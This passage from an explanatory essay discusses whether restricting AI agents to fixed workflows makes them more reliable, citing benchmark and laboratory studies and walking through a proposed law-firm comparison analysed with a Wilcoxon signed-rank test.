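Rabanser and colleagues found a hint that structure improves reliability. Their agents became more reliable on τ-bench than on GAIA, possibly because customer service tasks are more structured, though the researchers acknowledge that other differences between the benchmarks could explain this. They also found that agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in every run but in a different order. A fixed workflow removes much of that variation. The researchers didn't test whether fixing the order would make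 the final answers more consistent.

Controlled experiments give firmer evidence about particular constraints. In Singh and Pawar's experiment with planted errors, checks at every handoff left far fewer errors than a single check at the end. But in Xia and colleagues' analysis of annual reports, the system with fixed roles did worse than the flexible one. Knowing that a system is more restricted is therefore not enough to predict whether it will be more reliable. Both studies were laboratory tests, and none of the production evidence above compares tighter and looser versions of the same system on live work.

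A law firm could make that comparison on contracts that its lawyers have already reviewed by hand. Both versions of the system would use the same model and tools, but one would follow the state machine and the other would let an agent choose its own procedure. Each version would read every contract five times, and graders would mark whether each result was correct and complete without knowing which version had produced it.

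*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* uses a suitable statistical method, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. For each contract, the firm subtracts one version's number of successes from the other's, and it drops the contracts with no difference. It ranks the remaining differences by absolute size and adds up the ranks in favour of each version. If the restrictions had no effect, the two totals should be similar.

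Suppose the two versions differ on six contracts, with the restricted version ahead by 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1 successes on five and behind by 1 on the sixth. The ranks total 19.5 in its favour and 1.5 against. A result at least this lopsided would occur by chance about 9% of the time, so the firm would need more contracts before drawing a conclusion. It should also record how long its lawyers spend on each version. If the restricted one stops for approval more often, it may be more accurate only because the lawyers did more of the work.
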